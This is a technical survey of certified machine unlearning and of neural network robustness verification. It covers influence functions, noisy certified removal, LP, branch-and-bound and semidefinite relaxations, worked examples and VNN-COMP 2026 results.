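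The method also needs an upper bound on u. For logistic regression on feature vectors of length at most 1, the bound is 1/(λ²(n − 1)), where n is the number of examples and λ is the strength of the penalty on large weights. With a million examples and λ = 0.01, the bound is 0.01 per deletion. The bounds for successive deletions add up, and at ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001 the total must stay below 0.23σ. With σ = 1, the developer would have to retrain after 22 deletions. This bound is conservative. Guo and colleagues also derive a bound from the actual data. On handwritten digits, it was several orders of magnitude smaller but still far above the true size of the gradient.

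The proof requires a convex loss, because each b must determine a single minimum and the gradient must be zero only there. In the two-valley example, the gradient after the step is only 0.007, although the global minimum is 2 units away. In practice, certified removal therefore meant deleting data from a linear classifier on top of a fixed network. Guo and colleagues did this with a dataset of a million photographs of scenes, using a feature extractor trained on public images. Supporting more than 10,000 deletions lowered accuracy from 88.6 to 83.3 per cent. Each deletion took about half a second, while retraining the classifier took two minutes.

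### When the features learned from the deleted data

If the feature extractor also trained on the deleted example, the certificate guarantees only that the last layer looks as if it had trained on the same features without that example. Suppose one person's photographs led the network to learn a feature that responds only to that person's face. Deletion may reduce the last layer's weight on that feature to zero, but anyone with access to the activations could still use the feature to recognise the person.

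Guo and colleagues extend the guarantee to extractors trained with *differential privacy*, which adds noise during training to limit the effect of any one example. The total ε is the sum of the extractor's ε and the last layer's. On photographs of house numbers, with a total ε of about 0.1 and support for ten deletions, this combination was 71.2 per cent accurate, compared with 22.7 per cent for a network trained entirely with differential privacy.

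### Influence estimates in deep networks

Developers also use influence functions to find the training examples behind a behaviour, without deleting anything. To test the estimates, researchers delete examples, retrain the model and compare the actual effects with the estimated ones. In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) began with a network small enough to compute the exact Hessian. The rank correlation between estimated and actual effects was 0.97 when training included a penalty on large weights, but 0.51 without it. When they widened a network from 8 to 50 neurons per layer, the correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.56.

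Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, replied that the estimates are accurate, but for a different quantity from the effect of retraining from scratch. They traced most of the mismatch to three causes: influence functions start from the trained weights instead of new random ones, damping keeps the weights close to those trained values, and training usually stops before reaching a minimum. The remaining errors, from linearising and from solving the equations approximately, were much smaller.

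Influence functions approximate the *proximal Bregman response function* (PBRF), which raises the loss on the deleted example while penalising changes to the weights and to the model's predictions on the training data. The table gives rank correlations with the influence estimates for image classifiers trained on handwritten digits. Each correlation is based on only 20 deletions, so small differences mean little.

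| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the trained weights | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

Later work, including *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) and *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026), has adopted this interpretation. The interpretation supports using influence functions to find mislabelled examples, as Bae and colleagues did, but not to delete private data, because the PBRF is designed to preserve the old predictions, which the deleted example helped to shape.

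Another approach is to differentiate through the whole training run, holding the random starting point and data order fixed. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) used this method to predict the effect of removing a random 1 per cent of the training data. The rank correlation with retraining was 0.96 for a small image classifier and 0.97 for fine-tuning the language model Gemma 2B. The predictions became less accurate as they removed more data, and each test example required three to five times as much computation as training.

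Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, found that the method breaks down over a long run. When they trained a language model with 86 million parameters from scratch, 45 per cent of the scores overflowed. Clipping prevented the overflow, but the scores' correlation with the results of retraining was only about 0.2, compared with 0.86 or higher over windows of 100 training steps in a larger model. Scores for individual blocks of text from one run were almost useless for predicting those from another run with a different random seed. Even accurate scores only predict how deletion would change a chosen output, so the developer still has to produce the new model.

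### Certificates for non-convex models

Most certified methods for non-convex losses assume that the gradient changes smoothly, which rules out ReLU networks. *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (Koloskova, Allouah et al., 2025) avoids assumptions about the loss by abandoning the quadratic approximation. Its method limits the length of the trained weight vector, then fine-tunes on the remaining data, limiting the size of each gradient and adding Gaussian noise at every step. These limits keep models trained with and without the deleted data from starting too far apart, and the noise hides the remaining difference. Accuracy can fall almost to zero during the noisy phase, but ordinary fine-tuning then restores it.

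They deleted 10 per cent of the training data at ε = 1. The largest network they certified without a frozen part had 20,000 parameters. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it reached 50 per cent accuracy after 23 passes through the data, while retraining took 30. They also tested a three-layer classifier on top of a frozen, publicly trained ResNet-18. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, this reached 60 per cent after 32 passes, while retraining took 34.

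*Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* (2026) gives a reason to doubt these savings. A worst-case guarantee of this kind holds for any two starting models, including one with random weights. So if the procedure reliably reaches some accuracy from the trained model, it must be about as likely to reach it from random weights, and starting from random weights is retraining. If so, the retraining baseline in these experiments was not the fastest way to retrain.

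The settings that Koloskova and colleagues report for one CIFAR-10 run support this. Each of the 30 noisy steps halves the weights and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.25. Together, the steps shrink the original weights by a factor of about a billion, so hardly anything from the trained model can survive. Running the same procedure from random weights would show whether the trained model contributed anything.

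The problem is worse in larger models, because the length of the noise vector grows with the square root of the number of parameters. Large networks also tolerate little noise unless they are trained further afterwards. In *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026), adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to every weight cut the accuracy of ResNet-50, an image classifier, from 81.2 to 31.7 per cent.

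Other proofs make strong assumptions about the model or the data. *Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) assumes that training has nearly reached a maximum-margin solution and that the training examples are almost perpendicular to one another. The examples must be closer to perpendicular as the number of examples or neurons grows. *On Optimization Complexity of Second-Order Certified Unlearning* (Doikov and Koloskova, 2026) proves fast convergence for a new method based on second derivatives, but only for linear models.

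*Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) describes formal guarantees for large language models as still elusive. Most practical methods for these models use only gradients from the data to be forgotten. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) argues that the result of such methods depends on the path training took, so the same deletion can have different effects on two models trained on the same data.

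## Bounding a network's outputs with linear relaxations

Certificates of data removal mostly cover linear classifiers, but robustness certificates can cover deep, non-convex networks because a relaxation only has to contain every output the network can produce. The most common relaxations use linear inequalities.

The inputs to be checked usually form a box, in which each input xᵢ lies between a lower limit lᵢ and an upper limit uᵢ. For an image, the limits are each pixel's original value minus and plus a small ε. If the network assigns the original image to class c, the task for every other class k is to

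minimise f_c(x) − f_k(x) subject to lᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ uᵢ for every i

where f_c and f_k are the scores of the two classes. If a relaxation's lower bound on this minimum is positive for every k, no image in the box changes the answer. Otherwise, the relaxation has proved nothing.

### Interval bounds

The cheapest method computes a lower and an upper limit for every neuron, one layer at a time. For an affine layer Wx + b, let W₊ contain the positive weights and W₋ the negative ones, with zeros elsewhere. Then

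lower limit = W₊l + W₋u + b

upper limit = W₊u + W₋l + b

A weighted sum is smallest when inputs with positive weights are at their lower limits and inputs with negative weights are at their upper limits. ReLU never decreases, so applying it to the sum's lower and upper limits gives the limits after the activation. For example, if x₁ and x₂ lie between −1 and 1, then 3x₁ − 4x₂ + 1 lies between −6 and 8, and its ReLU lies between 0 and 8.

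These limits are exact for a neuron in the first layer. After that they can be too wide, because the method treats neurons in the same layer as independent. Suppose x and y lie between −1 and 1, one layer computes s = x + y and d = x − y, and the next computes (s + d)/2 and (s − d)/2, which are x and y again. Both s and d lie between −2 and 2, so the method gives x limits of −2 and 2. After ten repetitions of these two layers, the computed interval is 1,024 times as wide as the true one.

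### The triangle relaxation

A linear program avoids this problem by including the equations z = Wx + b themselves as constraints. Affine layers then add no error, and only the ReLUs need relaxing. If a neuron's input z can be anywhere between l and u, with l < 0 < u, its output y = ReLU(z) satisfies

y ≥ 0

y ≥ z

y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

The last inequality bounds the output from above by the line joining the two ends of the graph. Together, the three inequalities enclose a triangle, the smallest convex set that contains the graph. The largest possible error is at z = 0, where the true output is 0 but the triangle includes values up to −lu/(u − l). For l = −1 and u = 1, this error is 0.5.

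A neuron is *stable* if its input never changes sign over the box. It then computes either y = z or y = 0, so it needs no relaxation. All the error comes from unstable neurons, and narrower limits on their inputs make their triangles smaller. A solver can find good limits by minimising and maximising each neuron's input subject to the constraints on the layers below. This takes two linear programs per neuron, and Salman and colleagues point out that a practical network may have millions of neurons.

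Faster methods, such as CROWN and DeepPoly, keep one line above each unstable ReLU and one below it. The upper line is the top edge of the triangle, and the lower line is y ≥ αz for some α between 0 and 1. To find a lower bound on the output, the software works backwards from the last layer, replacing each unstable ReLU with its lower line if the ReLU's coefficient is positive and with its upper line if it is negative. The result is a linear function of the inputs, which has its minimum at a corner of the box. Every choice of α gives a valid bound, so the software can adjust α by gradient ascent to tighten the bound.

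In tests by Papamichail and colleagues, the distance between the relaxed and true outputs grew exponentially with depth and in proportion to the size of the box. Relaxations are therefore most useful for small boxes and shallow networks.

### Two neurons with the same input

The function 2ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x) is zero for every x, but the triangle relaxation cannot prove it. Let a = ReLU(x) and b = ReLU(2x), with x between −1 and 1. The constraints are

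max(0, x) ≤ a ≤ (x + 1)/2

max(0, 2x) ≤ b ≤ x + 1

At x = 0, the linear relaxations allow any a from 0 to 0.5 and any b from 0 to 1. Choosing a = 0.5 and b = 0 gives 2a − b = 1, while a = 0 and b = 1 gives −1. No other x allows a more extreme value, so the linear program returns a range of −1 to 1, compared with −2 to 2 from interval bounds.

Neither triangle could be any smaller. The error arises because the relaxation treats the two neurons separately and drops the equation that links them, b = 2a. Adding that equation would make the answer exact.

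The faster method cannot give a tighter bound than the linear program. Replacing a with its upper line and b with its lower line gives 2a − b ≤ x + 1 − 2αx, and the maximum of the right side over the box is 1 + |1 − 2α|. This bound is 2 when α is 0 or 1. It is smallest at α = ½, where it equals 1, the same as the linear program's bound.

### Why exact solutions barely helped

By 2019, researchers had several fast ways to approximate the linear program, but they did not know whether the bounds were loose because of the approximation or because of the triangles. Salman and colleagues answered this by solving the linear programs exactly for a range of image classifiers, which took more than 22 CPU-years.

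One measure was the smallest change per pixel that makes a classifier fail. A relaxation gives a certified lower bound on this number, and an attack that finds such a change gives an upper bound. Solving the relaxation exactly raised the lower bounds only slightly above those of a faster existing method, and the upper bounds from attacks were still 1.5 to 5 times larger. Since the true number lies between the two bounds, part of that gap could be due to weak attacks. But solving the relaxation exactly also did little to close the gap in estimated error rates, even where an exact verifier had supplied the true answer.

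Other verifiers of the time used the *dual* of the linear program, a maximisation problem in which every candidate solution gives a valid lower bound on the linear program's minimum. A solver can therefore stop early and still have a proven bound. But Salman and colleagues show that the best dual bound equals that minimum, so using the dual cannot give a tighter bound than solving the linear program itself.

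Some researchers instead took the dual of the original problem, without first relaxing the ReLUs. Salman and colleagues prove that this gives the same bound as relaxing them first, rather than a tighter one. The dual replaces each equation linking the layers with a linear penalty for violating it. This leaves a separate problem for each neuron, which minimises a linear function of z and y over the graph of y = ReLU(z). A linear function has the same minimum over the graph as over its convex hull, which is the triangle, so the dual gives the same bound whether or not the ReLUs are relaxed.

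The result also covers sigmoid, tanh and some kinds of pooling, but not semidefinite relaxations or constraints that involve several neurons at once.

### Relaxing whole layers at once

Since the error comes from treating neurons separately, an obvious remedy is to relax them together. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, prove that this is not enough, even if the relaxation uses the exact convex hull of every layer. Their example has two inputs between −1 and 1:

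v₁ = ReLU(−x₁ − 1.5x₂ − 0.5)

v₂ = ReLU(−x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5)

f = |v₁ − 1| + |v₂ − 1|

Each absolute value is the sum of two ReLUs.

The true minimum of f is 1. If both neurons are on, v₁ + v₂ = −2x₁ − 1, which is at most 1, so f = 2 − v₁ − v₂ is at least 1. If either neuron is off, its term in f equals 1. The input (−1, −⅓) gives v = (1, 0) and f = 1, so the network reaches this minimum.

The input (−1, −1) produces v = (2, 0), and (−1, 1) produces v = (0, 2). A layer-by-layer relaxation must include both points in a convex set, which then also contains their midpoint (1, 1), although no input produces it. The constraints on the next layer cannot remove this point, because they only describe how f depends on v and must allow the correct f for every v in the set. Since f = 0 at (1, 1), the relaxed minimum is at most 0.

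If the network's output were f − ½, it would always be at least ½, but the relaxation's lower bound would be −½ or less, too low to prove that the output is positive. The error also has no upper limit. Multiplying f by 1,000 raises the true minimum to 1,000, while the relaxed minimum is still at most 0.

A relaxation that treated both parts of this network together could remove the midpoint. Mao and colleagues therefore separate the two parts with extra layers that pass v₁ and v₂ on unchanged, as ReLU does with any non-negative number. With enough of these layers, the relaxation never treats both parts in the same group of layers.

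They prove that this defeats any relaxation limited to a fixed number of consecutive layers, or even to a fixed fraction of the network's depth, such as 99 per cent. For every such relaxation, every convex polytope of inputs with more than one point and every error size, there is a ReLU network on which the relaxation's error exceeds that size. They prove a similar result for sigmoid and tanh networks. A 2026 revision of the paper adds machine-checked proofs in Lean.

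Mao and colleagues call this the *universal convex barrier*, but the name is broader than the theorem. The convex hull of the whole network is also a convex relaxation and gives exact bounds, though it is hard to compute in general. The theorem also shows only that each relaxation fails on some network, so a relaxation may still be accurate on the network a developer wants to verify.

### Rewriting the network

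Some networks are easier to bound than others that compute the same function. Bollig's network for the larger of two numbers computes x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) when both inputs lie between 0 and 1. Treating the neurons as independent gave an upper bound of 2, but the true maximum is 1. The triangle relaxation bounds ReLU(x₁ − x₂) above by (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2, so the output is at most (x₁ + x₂ + 1)/2, which never exceeds 1.5. According to earlier work that Mao and colleagues cite, no ReLU network for this function has exact bounds under the triangle relaxation.

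A joint relaxation can add the inequality ReLU(x₁ − x₂) ≤ 1 − x₂, which holds because neither input exceeds 1. This gives an upper bound of 1 on the output, which is its true maximum. The inequality links an unstable neuron to x₂, which reaches the output through a stable one. An older joint method, k-ReLU, jointly relaxes only unstable neurons and still gives an upper bound of 1.5.

Mao and colleagues also prove that every ReLU network has an equivalent version on which a layer-by-layer joint relaxation is exact. But their construction adds layers that clip the output to its true minimum and maximum, so building it requires already knowing the bounds that the relaxation is meant to find. The theorem is more encouraging for developers who train a network to be verifiable, because it shows that requiring exact bounds need not limit which functions the network can compute.

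### Branch and bound

To verify a network as it stands, the usual remedy is to divide the problem into pieces on which the relaxation is tighter. This is *branch and bound*:

1. The verifier computes a relaxed lower bound for the whole box. If the bound is positive, the property holds.
2. Otherwise, the verifier runs an attack. If the attack finds a bad input, the property is false.
3. If neither step settles the question, the verifier picks an unstable ReLU and splits the problem in two. One piece has z ≤ 0 and y = 0, and the other has z ≥ 0 and y = z.
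4. It computes a bound for each piece, discards the pieces with positive bounds, and continues splitting the rest.

Splitting at x = 0 solves the example with 2ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x), because both neurons are inactive on one side and active on the other. In Mao and colleagues' example, splitting v₁ and v₂ gives four pieces, and the linear program returns at least 1 on each of them.

Each split removes an unstable neuron. When none are left in a piece, the network is affine there and the linear program is exact, so any bad point it finds is a real counterexample. Branch and bound is therefore complete given unlimited time. With n unstable neurons, it may need 2ⁿ pieces, and a verifier that reaches its time limit returns "unknown". Stopping early never creates a false proof, because the verifier declares the property true only after proving it on every piece.

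A tighter relaxation can reduce the number of pieces. Mao and colleagues show that computing exact bounds with the best layer-by-layer joint relaxation never requires more pieces than relaxing each neuron separately, and sometimes requires exponentially fewer. But each piece takes much longer to compute. The comparison also assumes that the single-neuron method keeps splitting until every neuron is stable, but a practical verifier can stop as soon as the bound is positive.

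### Joint bounds for a few neurons

*Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (Shmuel and Katz, May 2026) proposes a compromise in which the verifier relaxes a few neurons together and the rest separately. The verifier selects two or three unstable neurons from one layer, using a score adapted from methods that choose which neuron to split. It then computes inequalities on sums and differences of these neurons' relaxation errors. Two neurons need 4 inequalities, three need 20 and four would need 72, so the groups have to stay small.

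Shmuel and Katz added this to Marabou, an existing verifier, and tested it on 344 robustness problems for small networks that classify handwritten digits. They used the joint bounds only before the first split and DeepPoly after that. The table shows how many problems each version solved within 235 minutes.

| Initial bounds | Piecewise-linear networks (272 problems) | Other networks (72 problems) | Total |
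|---|---|---|---|
| DeepPoly, separate neurons | 174 | 28 | 202 |
| Joint bounds for a few neurons | 245 | 56 | 301 |
| Joint bounds for nearly all neurons | 40 | 54 | 94 |

Most of the gain on piecewise-linear networks came from one network with eight layers of 100 neurons, where the number of solved problems rose from 33 to 98. Computing joint bounds for nearly all neurons usually took too long, although on one network this solved all 36 problems while the selective method solved 29. Plain DeepPoly was faster than either method on many easy problems.

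Shmuel and Katz also report that the average time per solved problem fell by 17 per cent, but this figure is hard to interpret because the averages cover different sets of problems. Marabou did not enter the 2026 verification competition, so it is unclear whether the leading verifiers would benefit as much.

### What verifiers could handle in 2026

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* provides the best evidence on the current scale of verification. Eleven teams submitted tools in July 2026. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), reports eight teams the year before. The best tools ran bound propagation inside branch and bound on graphics processors.

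The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months with the coding assistant Claude Code, came second with 3,108. The table shows the winner's results on six sets of problems.

| Network | Parameters | Problems | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
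| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

When Reluplex, an early solver, was first run on the collision-avoidance networks, some runs took days or never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 problems with a limit of 116 seconds per problem, and the winner often needed only about two seconds.

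On the same networks, SuperSimple, a baseline that runs an attack and then computes bounds without splitting, proved only 54 of the 139 true properties. Over the whole main track, it produced 544 proofs to the winner's 1,982. The main-track gap somewhat exaggerates the benefit of splitting, because SuperSimple ran without a GPU and the designers of several problem sets had removed cases that simple bounds could already prove.

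Parameter count is a poor predictor of how hard a network is to verify. Stable neurons add no relaxation error, so a huge network with a small input box can be easier to verify than a small network with many unstable neurons. VGG16 was the largest network in the competition, and its only 18 problems ranged from changing one pixel to changing all 150,528 input values.

The vision transformers were much smaller but harder to verify. They have two or three layers and are only about 60 per cent accurate on CIFAR-10. The problems allow each pixel to change by at most 1/255 of its range. Attention requires relaxing products and softmax functions as well as ReLUs. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, but the result is hard to check. The designers had removed the images on which they could find an attack, so a tool that always answered "true" would probably have scored the same.

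Networks trained to be easy to verify can still be hard to verify. α,β-CROWN was run on 10,000 test images for each of six such networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, and timed out on 2,994 of the 60,000 cases, or 5 per cent. The competition used 60 of these cases, including 18 that had timed out, and the winner solved 38 of the 60.

The winner gave no answer on nearly all of the 209 problems it did not solve. Only one led to a penalty for an incorrect result, and it came from SoundnessBench, the set with planted counterexamples. Other tools had more penalties, including 94 for NeuralSAT and 58 for nnenum. These totals don't show how many proofs were false, because they include cases where a tool said that a counterexample existed but failed to supply a valid one. The relaxation itself cannot produce a false proof, though software bugs and rounding errors can.

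The competition's only language problems involved the sentence classifier, which has a single hidden layer of 128 neurons. Its inputs are sentence vectors produced by a separate language model, Sentence-BERT. One version of the classifier detects users asking whether they are talking to a robot, and the other detects medical questions. For each sentence, the designers generated misspellings and paraphrases and took the smallest box that contained all their vectors. A proof shows that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in that box. It does not cover a new paraphrase whose vector falls outside the box, and it does not verify Sentence-BERT. A counterexample is a vector that may not correspond to any sentence.

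## Bounding a network's outputs with semidefinite relaxations

The triangle relaxation gives 2ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x) a range of −1 to 1 because none of its constraints link the two neurons. A semidefinite program (SDP) can link them because its variables include the product of every pair of activations.

### From ReLUs to a matrix

Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, start by rewriting the ReLU. For a neuron with input x and output z, z = ReLU(x) holds exactly when

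z ≥ 0, z ≥ x and z(z − x) = 0

The equation makes z equal to either 0 or x, and the inequalities require it to be the larger of the two. The limits l ≤ x ≤ u can also be written as a quadratic inequality, x² ≤ (l + u)x − lu.

Let the vector v contain the number 1, all the inputs and all the activations, and let P = vvᵀ. The entries of P include the variables and all their products, so every constraint above is linear in P. For example, z² = xz becomes an equality between two entries of P. The only nonconvex requirement left is that P has the form vvᵀ, which holds exactly when its top-left entry is 1, it has no negative eigenvalues and its rank is one. Raghunathan and colleagues drop the rank condition, which leaves an SDP.

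The rank condition ensured that P described a single assignment of values to the activations. Without it, P can be the average of vvᵀ over several assignments, and the constraints only have to hold on average. Averaging over real runs of the network would not loosen the bound, since an average never exceeds the largest value in it. The relaxation gap comes from averaging over impossible assignments whose constraint violations cancel out. *A Unified View of SDP-based Neural Network Verification through Completely Positive Programming* (Brown, Schmerling and colleagues, 2022) traces the gap to the same cause.

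### Two neurons with shared inputs

Raghunathan and colleagues illustrate the SDP with two neurons, z₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and z₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), where both inputs lie between −ε and ε. The goal is to bound z₁ + z₂, whose true maximum is 2ε, reached whenever x₁ = ε.

The linear program (LP) replaces each ReLU with a triangle. Both neurons' inputs range from −2ε to 2ε, so the upper edges of the triangles are (x₁ + x₂ + 2ε)/2 and (x₁ − x₂ + 2ε)/2. These add up to x₁ + 2ε, so the LP's bound is 3ε.

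For the SDP, write E for the average over a blend. The constraint E[z²] = E[xz] implies that E[(z − x/2)²] = E[x²]/4. Since the square of an average is at most the average of the squares,

E[z] ≤ ½(E[x] + √E[x²])

Applying this to both neurons gives

E[z₁ + z₂] ≤ E[x₁] + ½(√E[(x₁ + x₂)²] + √E[(x₁ − x₂)²])

The two mean squares add up to 2E[x₁²] + 2E[x₂²], which is at most 4ε². Two numbers whose squares add up to at most 4ε² have a sum of at most 2√2·ε, so the SDP's bound is (1 + √2)ε, or about 2.41ε.

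An equal blend of two assignments reaches this bound. The table lists their values in units of ε alongside the real network's outputs.

| x₁ | x₂ | z₁ in the blend | Real z₁ | z₂ in the blend | Real z₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.71 | 2 | 0.71 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 0.71 | 0 | 1.71 | 2 |

Neither row is a possible run. The product z₁(z₁ − x₁ − x₂) should be zero in both, but it is −0.5 in the first row and 0.5 in the second, which average to zero.

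### Where the SDP is no better

For a single neuron, the SDP can be looser than the LP. Suppose x lies between −1 and 3 and its average is 0. The LP's triangle allows outputs up to 0.75. The SDP allows E[x²] to be as large as 3, so the output can reach √3/2, or about 0.87. No convex relaxation of a single neuron can be tighter than the triangle. Later SDPs, including the one in *Fast SDP certification of neural networks* (Boyer, Rambour and colleagues, 2026), add the triangle's upper edge as a constraint.

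The basic SDP also fails to improve on the LP for 2ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x) with x between −1 and 1. It allows an equal mixture of x = 1 and x = −1 in which the first neuron has its correct outputs of 1 and 0, but the second neuron outputs 0 in both cases. The second neuron should output 2 when x = 1, but the SDP only requires its output to be at least 2x on average, and 2x averages zero. The expression equals 2 when x = 1 and 0 when x = −1, which averages to 1, so the SDP's maximum is 1.

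One more inequality fixes this example. If two ReLUs have inputs x and y and outputs a and b, then (b − a)(b − a − (y − x)) ≤ 0, because a ReLU's output never changes by more than its input does. *Tight Semidefinite Relaxations for Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks* (Azuma, Kim and Yamashita, 2025) describes this constraint as part of DeepSDP, an earlier SDP verifier. In the blend above, the left side averages 1, which violates the inequality. Adding the inequality to the basic SDP forces the second output to be exactly twice the first.

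### How much tighter the bounds are

Raghunathan and colleagues prove that the SDP's advantage over the LP can grow with the size of the network. They take a layer with d inputs between −1 and 1, m neurons and random weights of −1 or 1, and bound the sum of the neurons' outputs. At x = 0, the triangle relaxation allows every neuron to output d/2 at once, so the LP's bound is at least md/2. With high probability, the SDP's bound is at most a constant times (m√d + d√m). If m = d, the ratio of the LP's bound to the SDP's therefore grows at least in proportion to √d.

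The SDP does better than the LP because it limits the length of the whole output vector. In the real network, |z|² = zᵀWx, so |z| is at most ‖W‖·|x|, where ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. The SDP keeps the products needed for this argument, whereas the LP has only a separate limit for each neuron. The theorem concerns random weights and one particular sum, so it doesn't predict the gain on a trained network.

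The original experiments used three classifiers of handwritten digits, none trained with this SDP in mind. Two had a single hidden layer of 500 neurons, and the third had hidden layers of 200, 100 and 50. Each pixel could change by up to 0.1. The table gives percentages of 1,000 test images. The error rate under an attack is a lower bound on the true worst-case error, and the share of images that a method fails to certify is an upper bound.

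| Network and training | Error under attack | Not certified by SDP | Not certified by LP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 neurons, trained with a gradient bound | 15 | 20 | 97 |
| 500 neurons, trained with an LP bound | 18 | 20 | 22 |
| 200, 100 and 50 neurons, trained on attacks | 9 | 18 | 100 |

The LP worked well only on the network trained to suit it. The last row probably exaggerates the LP's weakness, because both methods took their limits for the hidden neurons from interval arithmetic, and an LP with tighter limits could have certified more images. The SDP also depends on these limits. It failed on more than 90 per cent of images when Raghunathan and colleagues removed the quadratic constraints that impose them on the hidden layers.

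*SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides a cleaner comparison, in which the SDP and the LP both used tight limits computed by linear programming. The test used a small digit classifier and allowed any change to the image with a Euclidean length of at most 1. The SDP certified 53 per cent of images and the LP 9 per cent, while attacks showed that no method could certify more than 54 per cent. The SDP took about 18 minutes per image and the LP 75 seconds.

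### When the SDP is exact

If the SDP has a solution of rank one, that solution corresponds to a real run of the network and the bound is exact. Azuma and colleagues show that this happens for a single neuron ReLU(x + b) when the centre of the input interval is at least −b. If the centre is lower, the bound can be loose. For ReLU(x) on the interval from −3 to 0.5, the true maximum is 0.5 but the SDP's bound is 0.61.

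They also state that the SDP is always exact for one hidden layer if the input set is a ball. The same example contradicts this, because an interval is a one-dimensional ball. Their proof treats as constants some coefficients that depend on the solution. The condition for one neuron does not extend to several, since the two-neuron example is centred at zero with no biases and still has a gap.

Zhang (2020), in *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples*, studies how far an input must move to bring the output within a distance ρ of a target. For one neuron, the inputs that the SDP allows lie on one side of a hyperbola in a plane. The horizontal axis holds real inputs, and the vertical axis measures the spread of a blend of inputs. The SDP's bound on the distance is exact when the allowed point nearest the starting input lies on the horizontal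 axis. Suppose the input starts at −1, the target output is 1 and ρ = 0.8. A real input must reach 0.2, a distance of 1.2, but the nearest point on the hyperbola is off the axis and only 1.04 away, so the SDP understates the neuron's robustness. With this start and target, the SDP is loose for ρ from 0.5 up to 1 and exact otherwise.

Zhang proves that the SDP relaxation is exact for a whole hidden layer if ρ is small enough and the neurons' starting inputs are close enough to the target outputs. The proof also requires WWᵀ to be invertible, so the layer cannot have more neurons than inputs. The usual robustness question corresponds to an infinitely large ρ, so the proof does not cover it. With several layers, the SDP is usually loose.

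### Requiring every product to be non-negative

Brown and colleagues found a convex problem with no gap. They describe each neuron by two non-negative numbers, its output z and the difference z − x, whose product must be zero. They require P to be *completely positive*, meaning it is a blend of assignments whose entries are all non-negative. Non-negative products that average zero must each be zero, so every assignment in the blend obeys the ReLU rule. Constraints on both the layer equations and their squares make every assignment consistent with the network's weights too. The problem is convex, but even checking whether a matrix is completely positive is NP-hard.

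Their practical version is the *doubly non-negative* relaxation, which requires only that P has no negative eigenvalues and no negative entries. This is again an SDP, and it solves 2ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x) exactly. Let a and b be the two outputs, and let a′ = a − x and b′ = b − 2x. Then 2a − b equals 2a′ − b′, so

E[(2a − b)²] = E[(2a − b)(2a′ − b′)] = 4E[aa′] − 2E[ab′] − 2E[a′b] + E[bb′]

The ReLU constraints make E[aa′] and E[bb′] zero, and the other two averages cannot be negative, so the right side is at most zero. The left side is an average of squares and cannot be negative, so it must be zero, which means 2a − b is zero throughout the blend.

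The relaxation can still leave a gap on larger problems, because the assignments in the blend may contain negative numbers even if all the averages are non-negative. *(DNN)²* (Zhang, Papalia and colleagues, August 2026) tested the relaxation on small networks with two inputs and random weights. The relaxation matched the exact answer in all but two cases, while the basic SDP became looser as the networks grew wider or deeper. Nobody yet knows whether it stays this accurate on large trained networks.

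The paper's main contribution is a way to solve the relaxation with less computation. The method represents P as YYᵀ, where Y has only two columns, and optimises over Y. This greatly reduces the number of variables but makes the problem non-convex. The search can stop at a local optimum less severe than the network's true worst case, so treating that value as a bound could certify an unsafe network.

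They therefore check each answer for global optimality. Every constraint has a *multiplier*, a number that measures how strongly the constraint affects the optimum. The multipliers define a matrix S, and if S has no negative eigenvalues, the solution is globally optimal for the relaxation. In the basic SDP, a solution normally has only one set of valid multipliers, so testing that set is enough. The non-negativity constraints allow many sets, and the solver may return one that fails the test even though another would pass. Zhang and colleagues therefore search for the set that maximizes the smallest eigenvalue of S.

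In their tests, the search never accepted a suboptimal solution. The method found the relaxation's global optimum in 84 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the network's shape. But the search requires solving an SDP as large as the one they wanted to avoid, so the complete method does not yet scale. They suggest the search could be made faster by stopping at the first set of multipliers that passes.

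### The cost of solving an SDP

P has a row for every input and neuron, so its number of entries grows with the square of their total. For the network with hidden layers of 200, 100 and 50 neurons, P has 1,135 rows and about 645,000 distinct entries. Raghunathan and colleagues' solver took about 25 minutes per image on a four-core processor, compared with 5 minutes for the LP.

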